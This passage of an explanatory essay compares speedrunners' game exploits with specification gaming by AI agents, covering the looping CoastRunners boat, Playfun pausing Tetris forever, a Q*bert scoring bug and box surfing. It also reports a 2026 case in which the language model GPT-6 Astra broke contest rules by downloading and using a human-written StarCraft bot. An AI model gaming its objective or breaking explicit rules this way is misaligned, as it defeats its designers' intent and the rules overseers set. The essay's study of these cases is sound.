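Looking ahead matters because Mario's death often becomes unavoidable well before it happens. If he jumps too late to clear a pit, his position still improves for several frames, and the fall appears only if the search looks further ahead.

Testing 40 moves with 40 futures each takes 1,600 trials for every ten frames of play, or 680,000 frames at an average of 425 per future. FCEUX took about half a millisecond per frame, so the trials would take 340 seconds on one processor thread, or 28 seconds on the 12 threads of Murphy's computer. He reports a similar speed of about an hour for 1,000 frames, or 36 seconds per ten-frame move.

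### Mario's pit and the paused game of Tetris

Mario finished level 1-1 of *Super Mario Bros.* every time. Level 1-2 was much harder because of a ledge with four coins and a dead end. In earlier versions, Mario jumped up for the coins and then kept jumping against the wall until time ran out, since leaving the ledge meant going back. After the correction to the weights, he collected the coins, turned round and finished the level, but then jumped into the first pit in 1-3.

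Murphy thinks this was the best available future according to the scoring function. Dying set Mario back only one screen, and the function didn't track the number of lives. HappyLee's random jumper uses a far simpler search but finished the whole game, and one reason must be that its rules always count death as a failure.

Playfun also exploited a quirk that a person would be unlikely to use. *Super Mario Bros.* counts any contact with an enemy as a stomp if Mario is moving downward, even if the enemy is above him. In one run, Mario bounced off a Goomba, rose toward the feet of another and began to fall just before they touched. The contact killed the second Goomba and bounced Mario up to a platform he couldn't otherwise have reached.

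The program played *Tetris* badly and never completed a line. Every piece that lands earns a few points, so the program dropped pieces as soon as possible instead of fitting them together. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed Start to pause and never resumed.

Murphy had pressed Start to get through the menus, so the recording included Start as a possible move. By the time the program paused *Tetris*, every future without a pause presumably ended in a loss, so it could pause without any concept of defeat. Murphy suspects that pausing *Bubble Bobble* even registered as slight progress, because values such as the position in the music kept rising. The program paused that game for about 1,000 frames until it found a random future that worked, then resumed and killed three monsters. Pausing could therefore give the search more time, but in *Tetris* the stack of pieces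 was already too high for extra time to help.

The assumption that success makes values rise also fails in fighting games, where a player wins by lowering the opponent's health. In *The Karate Kid*, the hero used up his strongest kicks on weak opponents and often punched when nobody was near.

### Memorizing Atari games

Most research on automatic game playing in those years used the Atari 2600. The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games in an emulator. Researchers use it mainly to test reinforcement learning (RL) agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to choose actions that increase a numerical reward, here the game score. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

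The Arcade Learning Environment was originally deterministic, and each game always started in the same state. A program could therefore score well by memorizing a sequence of actions, without using the picture. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with a method called the Brute.

The Brute stores everything it has tried as a tree, in which each branch is a sequence of actions and the pictures and rewards that followed. In a deterministic game, one trial of a sequence is enough to know its result. The program replays the best sequence found so far, occasionally takes a random action instead, and keeps the new branch if it leads to a higher score. Unlike JaffarPlus, it doesn't merge branches that reach the same game state, so it has to learn what follows from each one separately.

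Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN, a neural network that learns to estimate from the picture how much reward each action will bring. Each program played for 50 million frames, or more than nine days of game time. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games, first in the deterministic environment and then with the random disturbance the researchers proposed as a remedy.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, disturbed | DQN, deterministic | DQN, disturbed |
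|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without the disturbance, the Brute roughly doubled DQN's score in two of the five games but did much worse in the other three. In an earlier comparison that used a different scoring method, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

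Machado and colleagues objected to such methods because they wanted the games to measure general decision-making ability, which is not a concern for TAS authors. In most practical problems, nobody can reproduce a situation exactly and replay a list of actions.

### Sticky actions

Researchers had already tried starting each game with a random number of frames in which the agent does nothing. This doesn't help much, because if the number is between 0 and 30, there are only 31 possible starts, and a program can memorize a sequence of inputs for each. In *Freeway*, the idle frames don't even change what happens afterward.

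Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions instead. On every frame, the environment ignores the agent's chosen action with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the action from the previous frame. They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the chance that it starts exactly $k$ frames late is

$$\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma).$$

(The paper's formula has the two probabilities reversed.) The action starts on time in 75 percent of cases, one frame late in 19 percent and two frames late in 5 percent.

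An input file can't adapt to these delays. Suppose it holds the jump button for a single frame and then releases it.

| What happens | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The environment repeats "no button" on the frame of the press | 25% | Mario doesn't jump, since the file has already moved on to the release |
| Both actions take effect on time | 56.25% | Mario makes the planned jump |
| The press works, but the environment repeats it | 18.75% | Mario may jump too high |

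A frame on which the buttons stay the same carries no risk, because repeating the previous action changes nothing. A file in which the buttons change $c$ times therefore plays back exactly with probability

$$0.75^c.$$

| Changes of buttons | Chance of exact playback |
|---|---|
| 3 | 42% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 1 in 1.8 million |

HappyLee's 2026 run of the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2* lasts 464 seconds. Even if its buttons changed only once a second, the chance of exact playback would be about 1 in $10^{58}$. Some delays would not matter, but many tricks in a TAS require an input on an exact frame.

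An agent that looks at the screen can press a button again if the first press doesn't register. Agents in these experiments also usually hold each action for four or five frames, and the chance that an action fails to register on four frames in a row is only 0.4 percent. In *Q\*bert*, where one wrong jump takes the hero off a pyramid, the agent can stop pressing a direction before he lands at the edge, so the old action probably won't continue long enough to push him over.

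The scores support this explanation. The Brute lost between 62 and 100 percent of its score in each game, while DQN lost at most 11 percent. Sarsa, a second learning method, lost nearly a fifth of its score in two games, so the disturbance lowered the learning agents' scores too, but by much less than the Brute's.

### Go-Explore

A few Atari games remained very hard for learning agents because they rarely give rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the hero has to get past many dangers before he scores anything, so an agent that starts with random actions seldom finds out what earns points. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) found no earlier method that had scored at all in *Pitfall!* with sticky actions.

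"First return, then explore" attributes the poor exploration of earlier reinforcement-learning methods to two weaknesses. An agent can lose track of a promising area while exploring elsewhere, and it can fail to return to a distant place because it keeps experimenting on the way. If an agent knows a route of 500 actions but takes a random action 1 percent of the time, it completes the route without a random action in $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent, of attempts.

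A savestate solves both problems. Go-Explore, the method that Ecoffet and colleagues developed at Uber, works as follows:

1. It starts an archive that contains only the opening state of the game.
2. It picks a state from the archive at random, with a preference for promising ones.
3. It restores that state directly, without replaying the route.
4. It takes 100 random actions. With 95 percent probability, each action repeats the one before, so the hero usually keeps going in one direction for a while.
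5. It sorts the states it reaches into cells, or groups of similar states.
6. If a cell is new, it stores the state and the actions that led there. If the cell already has a state, it replaces that state only if the new route has a higher score or is shorter.

Go-Explore's repeated actions produce long button presses, which BizHawk's Basic Bot rarely produces. Its archive is similar to the store of states in JaffarPlus, but Go-Explore deliberately treats some different states as the same. This lets it cover a large game with a small archive, but it may discard a state it needs later.

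In the general version, a cell is a small, coarse gray copy of the picture. If the copy is too coarse, every picture looks the same and the search never finds anything new. If it is too detailed, nearly every frame becomes a cell. The program therefore tests different sizes on a sample of recent pictures and prefers those with a high value of

$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{|n/T-1|+1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of cells, $T$ is the desired number, and $H$ measures how evenly the pictures are spread among the cells, with a maximum of 1. A perfectly even spread over the desired number of cells gives 1, and an even spread over four times as many gives 0.5.

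A second version uses game-specific knowledge. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a cell consists of the level, the room, the hero's approximate position and the keys he holds. Leaving out the keys would cause the same failure as in the earlier locked-door example. This version also concentrates on the furthest level, dividing a cell's chance of selection by ten for each level it is behind.

### From a sequence to a policy

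At this point, Go-Explore has produced something very like a TAS, a list of actions that works only if nothing changes. Ecoffet and colleagues then use the best lists as demonstrations to train an RL agent, in a stage they call robustification. The agent first practices from a point near the end of a demonstration. Once it does well enough, its starting point moves further back, until it can play from the beginning. Sticky actions disturb the game throughout training, so the agent has to learn to recover from small errors.

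Turning a list into a policy can raise or lower the score. In *Gravitar*, the lists scored 13,385 on average and the trained agents 7,588. In *Berzerk*, the score rose from 131,216 to 197,376, because training improved on the demonstrations and could draw on ten of them.

The table gives average scores with sticky actions. The comparison with other methods shows the position in 2020.

| Player | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* |
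|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken pictures | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game, but without restoring states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

When given knowledge of the game, the search found all 255 rooms of *Pitfall!*, and the trained agents came close to the maximum score of 112,000. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents beat the human record of 1.2 million. The 400,000-frame time limit was the main barrier to higher scores. Without it, one agent often passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of play.

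### The dispute over restoring states

The argument about Go-Explore began before these results. When Uber announced the method in November 2018, it reported more than 35,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* without using knowledge of the game, over three times the previous best. Alex Irpan (2018) wrote the same day, before the paper was out, that the results were controversial. Uber later added a section on randomness to the announcement to explain how its results related to other versions of the test.

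One complaint is that a method that searches a deterministic game has only memorized it. The tests with sticky actions largely rule this out, because a memorized list of inputs would have failed them, as the Brute did.

The other complaint is that the comparison was unequal. An ordinary agent has to play its way back to a distant room each time, and any mistake on the way ends the attempt, while Go-Explore loads a saved state and gets there immediately without risk. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that researchers already train most agents in simulators, including agents that later control real robots, and that any simulator can save its state. They also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf and was rewarded only for success. A standard RL method never earned a reward in a billion frames, but Go-Explore found solutions, and the policies trained on them worked in 99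 percent of trials.

This is a good reason to use savestates when they are available, but it doesn't show how well the method would do without them. The last row of the table is better evidence, because in that version the agent learns to return to a cell by playing, in a game that is random from the start. It still scored about eight times as much as the best earlier method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so remembering places and returning to them is useful even without savestates. However, this version relied on knowledge of rooms and keys, which gave it an advantage over general-purpose methods. It also scored only about an eighteenth as much as the version that restored states, although its scores were still rising when training ended.

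### Exploring games to test them

In *Taking the Scenic Route* (2019), Zhan, Aytemiz and Smith wanted to see as much of a game as possible within minutes, which didn't require a policy. The aim was to let people search a game's scenes or check a new game before an app store published it. They used BizHawk and tested their method on games for consoles from the Atari 2600 to the Nintendo 64.

The simplest method was to press nothing and record the demonstration the game played by itself. Another was to press buttons at random, with each button as likely as it was in human play. People rarely press Start after the opening menus, so the random presses rarely included it, and the game sometimes stayed on the title screen until the demonstration began.

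A third method used savestates. A neural network turned each picture into a list of 256 numbers, with similar scenes getting similar lists. The program picked a random point in the space of possible lists, loaded the saved state closest to it, held a random button combination for half a second and saved the result. Random points often fall where the program has few saved states, so the search tends to spread outward. Zhan and colleagues report that automatic methods explored about as effectively as human players did in the same amount of time. The people had no savestates, and most had never played the game before, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would do against an experienced player.

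*Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* applies the archive method to game worlds of many square miles to find which places a player can reach. Developers can also test this by replaying recorded inputs, but recordings stop working when the level changes, and they can't show that a forbidden area is closed off. Developers can rerun a search after each change, and if it gets into a forbidden area, the sequence of actions shows them how. If it doesn't get in, a player may still find a way in that the search missed.

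## Exploits found by speedrunners and by learning agents

A developer runs a reachability search to find ways into forbidden areas and block them. A speedrunner would welcome the same discovery, but a researcher training an agent to play the level as designed would see it as a failure.

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behavior that meets the literal terms of an objective but misses the outcome the designer wanted. In one of the roughly 60 examples they had collected, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

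Krakovna and colleagues point out that whether a loophole is good or bad depends on the researchers' goal. If they only want to test a learning algorithm on an Atari game, a loophole is a good sign, because the program has found a new way to raise the score. A loophole is a problem when they want the program to stack blocks, and the fault is then in the reward, not the algorithm.

In a speedrun, the person who sets the objective wants loopholes to be exploited. *styng's PC Sonic Mania "Encore Mode" in 27:23.417* (styng, 2026) lists "Abuses programming errors and glitches" among the run's objectives. But speedrunners also reject some shortcuts. TASVideos prefers a slower run to a faster one that exploits a known fault in the emulator, and live leaderboards for *Super Mario Bros.* ban pressing left and right at the same time. Much like a carefully written reward for a learning agent, these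 rules determine which shortcuts count.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

Three well-known agent exploits date from 2016 to 2019, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the oldest, by an RL agent playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, though most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the boat was racing.

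The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. If the course has 40 targets and takes 80 seconds, a boat that finishes the race hits at most 40 targets. A boat that hits three targets every five seconds hits 48 in the same time and can then keep going.

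Nothing in the game malfunctioned. If the goal had been the highest score, as in the *Pac-Man Championship Edition* runs, the circling boat would have been a good solution. eien86's first *Pac-Man* bot had the opposite problem, because he wanted points and his scoring function led to too few.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. They note that such rewards can change which behavior is best unless they are potential-based. In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and rewards the agent for the change in that number. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total over a route from $s_0$ to $s_n$ is

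$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\Phi(s_i)-\Phi(s_{i-1})\big)=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is the boat's distance along the course, a full circle earns no extra reward in total because the boat ends where it began. Every route from the start to the finish earns the same total extra reward, so these rewards can't make a slow route better than a fast one.

OpenAI also suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race. That would probably have prevented the circling, but it would also make an agent less likely to find a good shortcut that people don't know. Learning from human play also doesn't prevent every exploit, since Murphy's Playfun derived its objective from a recording of a person playing and still paused *Tetris* forever.

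### Nearly a million points in Q\*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. This is not reinforcement learning in the narrow sense, because the method doesn't try to work out which actions earned the points. It compares only the total scores of whole games:

1. The program starts with a network whose 1.7 million settings are random.
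2. It makes 798 copies and changes the settings of each slightly at random.
3. Each copy plays one game.
4. The program ranks the copies by score and moves the original network toward a weighted average of the best 50. The best copy gets about 8 percent of the weight, and the fiftieth about 0.02 percent.
5. It repeats the process from the new network.

The researchers trained three networks per game, each for ten hours on 400 processors. The networks received only small grayscale images of the screen and held each action for four frames in most games, including *Q\*bert*.

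In *Q\*bert*, the hero hops around a pyramid of platforms. One network completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million before the time limit. The researchers write that they don't know why.

The exploit was also unreliable. The researchers tested the finished network in 30 games, each starting with up to 30 idle actions, and it scored low in 22 of them. Its average was 263,242 points, which is consistent with scores near a million in the other eight. The other two networks averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, so they apparently never found the bug.

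A TAS author could have looked for the cause by comparing the game's memory in a successful and a failed attempt, then played the inputs back on an Atari console to rule out an emulator error. Chrabaszcz and colleagues were comparing training methods, so they had less reason to investigate, and they report neither test.

The paper describes another solution, which relies on the game's scoring instead of a bug. The hero jumps off the pyramid when an enemy is next to him. The enemy follows and dies, and the points for killing it earn back the life the hero lost. The agent repeats this instead of finishing the level.

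### Surfing on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated 3D world. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with boxes, ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents can grab boxes and ramps or lock them in place.

On each step, every hider gets 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps, but for the first 96 the seekers can't move and neither side scores. The agents get no reward for using the objects.

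The agents learned by playing against each other, and a standard reinforcement learning method updated their networks. When one side found a new strategy, the other side could earn more reward by learning to counter it.

| Games played | New behavior |
|---|---|
| about 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them. |
| about 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters. |
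| about 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. |
| 380 million | Seekers take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. |
| later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter. |

The ride, which the researchers call box surfing, works because an agent can push itself in any direction even when it isn't touching the ground. If it holds on to the box beneath it while pushing, the box moves too. The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted chasing and fort building but not box surfing.

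Packt Hub lists three more exploits from the project. Hiders used a flaw in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, agents lose 10 points if they go too far outside an 18-meter square.

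It's hard to say which of these behaviors are specification gaming. The researchers hadn't rewarded seekers for using ramps either, but they presented ramp use as a success and surfing as an unwanted effect of small errors in the simulation. In both cases, the seekers got into a shelter and saw the hiders, which was all they were rewarded for. Krakovna and colleagues concede that welcome and unwelcome surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart.

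They also warn against dismissing simulator bugs as irrelevant to the real world. They see the deeper problem as a false assumption by the designer. Someone who sets a program to optimize traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the software controlling the roads has no security holes. TAS makers face a similar problem when a trick turns out to depend on an emulator error.

### A copied StarCraft program

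In October 2026, a language model was widely reported to have broken the rules of a programming contest, rather than exploiting a glitch in a game. In a series of contests called StarSkirmish, language models write programs, or bots, that play the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. The models may practice against bots written by people. Bauer reports in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that the rules of one contest forbade the models to read those bots' source code, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra downloaded the code of Stardust, one of the strongest.

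Playtech.ro's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* reports that on 2 October Astra, which had been struggling against its opponents, began using Stardust in place of its own bot. The organizer, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code, and the contest continued. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, calls the switch stealing a human's work.

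Krakovna and colleagues illustrate specification gaming with a student who copies homework instead of learning the material. Astra's shortcut is very similar, but Astra also broke an explicit rule, unlike the boat in *CoastRunners*. These details come from press reports, not from McPheeters himself, so they may not be fully accurate.

The incident provides little evidence about whether language models can find glitches, because StarCraft worked normally throughout. TAS makers don't necessarily consider it cheating to use someone else's work. For example, eien86 based his *Metroid* run on an existing one and credited its author, The8bitbeast.

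### Comparing the exploits

The table compares TAS makers with the agents in the three older cases.

| | TAS makers | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The shortest time, with glitches welcome, as in styng's *Sonic Mania* run | The highest reward, even if the designer dislikes the method, as in *CoastRunners* |
| Access to memory and code | Often both. MrWint built a model of Mario's movement from a disassembly of the game. | Usually neither. The *Q\*bert* network saw only the picture. |
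| Ability to rewind | Any frame, any number of times. Challenger's *Prince of Persia* run lists 62,095 rerecords. | Usually none. Each *Q\*bert* attempt was a new game. |
| Length of the exploit | Up to hours. Mario swims for 5.4 hours to build up speed in one *Super Mario 64* route. | Often a short pattern. The boat hits the same three targets on every lap. |
| Tolerance of a one-frame error | Often none. In *Illusion of Gaia*, each reset has to fall between two particular writes within one frame. | Varies. Surfing worked with randomly placed walls, but the *Q\*bert* trick failed in 22 of 30 games. |
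| Explanation of the cause | Often exact. Players traced the controller trick in *Super Mario Bros. 3* to the loop that reads the buttons. | Left to people. Baker and colleagues explained surfing, but nobody on the *Q\*bert* project explained the blinking platforms. |
| Independent check | Other people replay the file, and some play it on a console. Bigbass did so with the 13-frame *Super Mario Bros. 3* run. | Others can rerun published code. Baker and colleagues released theirs. |

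Challenger (2026) submitted the *Prince of Persia* run on 1 October in *Challenger's SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383*. The run, on the Super Nintendo version, corrupts the game and skips 15 levels in the first minute.

Almost every row has exceptions. Go-Explore can return to a saved state, so not every learning method has to start again after a mistake. The hide-and-seek agents couldn't read the simulator's code, but they received the positions and speeds of the objects they could see. During training, a second network that estimated their future reward also received the simulation's complete state, including everything hidden behind walls.

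Some exploits by speedrunners are short, such as the 13-frame run of *Super Mario Bros. 3*, though planning it took detailed knowledge of how the game reads the controller. An agent that holds each action for four frames could not have performed that exploit. It also could not reset the console in the middle of a save unless its designers had included the reset button among its actions.

The agents' exploits can be more flexible than an input file. A seeker that has learned to surf can still do so when the boxes, ramps and walls are in new places, whereas a TAS works from only one starting state. Speedrunners don't need this flexibility because their starting state never changes, but it makes an exploit in a robot or a traffic system more serious, since small changes to the surroundings won't stop it.

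### Do speedrunners find deeper exploits?

The best examples of deep exploits come from speedrunners, whether "deep" means that an exploit needs many preparatory steps that bring no benefit by themselves or that it reaches beyond the game's rules into its memory and code.

In the original *Super Mario Bros.*, players have found a way to run code of their own, as HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* explains. It works only in the version for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese disk drive, and roughly as follows:

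1. The player beats the game once, which replaces every Goomba with a Buzzy Beetle, an enemy that will follow the player to the right.
2. The player enters the Minus World, a glitched level, and passes its first flagpole. An endless stream of enemies appears there, and the player uses them to crash the game by overloading it with objects.
3. After a reset, the player causes the crash again, this time while walking as Fire Luigi on the right side of the screen just as a glitched Bowser appears. Instead of freezing, the game restarts in an altered state.
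4. That state depends on the height of a Blooper, a squid that follows the player. At the right height, the game runs the player's code as soon as a power-up appears.
5. The code loads the ending.

Most of these steps would earn little or no reward from a program that rewarded Mario for moving right. The fastest known route that uses them takes 5:15, about 20 seconds longer than the live record without them, so even a search for faster times might reject them. *DS Pokémon* (CasualPokePlayer, 2026) presents a TAS that does save time, by corrupting the save file of *Pokémon Platinum* so that the player can walk out of bounds to the room where the game ends.

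None of the three agent exploits is comparable. The boat used the normal scoring rules, and surfing required only a box, a ramp and a permissive movement rule. The *Q\*bert* bug may involve more of the game's internal workings, but nobody can tell without an explanation of it.

This supports the claim that speedrunners have documented deeper exploits, but it is much weaker evidence that people are better at finding them, because the people and the agents had very different resources.

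Players had 40 years to find the *Super Mario Bros.* bug and also needed some luck. According to PlayGround.ru's *В Super Mario Bros. нашли крупнейший баг за 40 лет*, the discovery began with the crash that LuigiSidekick had come across in the Japanese sequel. A speedrunner called Kosmic then gathered a group to see whether something similar was possible in the original. The group could draw on disassembled code and decades of other people's glitches, including the Minus World. The *Q\*bert* network, by contrast, started with random settings and trained for ten hours.

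The way people choose examples also makes the comparison unfair. Speedrunners have searched thousands of games, and the famous glitches are the best of what they found. The agent cases come from a few research projects, most of which were not designed to find exploits. An agent may find an odd trick that nobody reports because it earned little reward.

More training could lead agents to exploits they had missed. In its post on the hide-and-seek project, OpenAI reports that researchers tried updating the networks with batches of experience a quarter or an eighth of the usual size. With these smaller batches, the agents never learned to lock the ramps away within the number of games allowed. Someone who had seen only those experiments would have concluded that the method couldn't teach agents to do so. Krakovna and colleagues likewise expect a better algorithm to find intricate loopholes that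 a weaker one would miss.

Computing power alone doesn't seem to be enough, however. The 380 million games before surfing appeared contain about 91 billion steps. eien86's *Pac-Man* search made roughly a hundred times as many trials, with savestates, and WarHippy could still improve the result by hand. The seekers had an advantage because they had already been rewarded for learning most of the skills they needed. They had learned to move objects and climb ramps because this helped them get into shelters, and they only had to combine these skills in a new way. In the *Super Mario Bros.* exploit, by contrast, a player gains nothing from the crashes until the last step works.

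Agents might do as well as speedrunners if they had the same tools, and some evidence supports this. Go-Explore's much higher scores with savestates show how much rewinding can help, and language models can read program code, which the agents of 2016 to 2019 could not. Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, reports a warning that AI can now find security bugs in games. Such bugs sometimes let a player corrupt memory, which is also how many of the most powerful speedrunning glitches work. But this is an expert's warning, not a measurement, and it doesn't show whether a model could turn a bug into a fast route through the game.

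In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model one hour to write a *StarCraft* bot, with practice games but no internet access. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7 percent of its games against the three strongest human-written bots. People had worked on bots of this kind for years, so the result again compares unequal amounts of effort. It also measures how well models write a bot to play the game, which is a different skill from looking for errors in it.

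None of these projects gave people and agents the same game, tools and time. A fair test would give both an emulator, savestates, a memory viewer and the disassembled code, then count the glitches that replay on a console and that their finders can explain. The game would have to be obscure, because a language model has probably read many descriptions of the glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* and might recall one rather than discover it. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting new bugs in a game, although planted bugs may be easier to find than the accidental ones that speedrunners spend years looking for.
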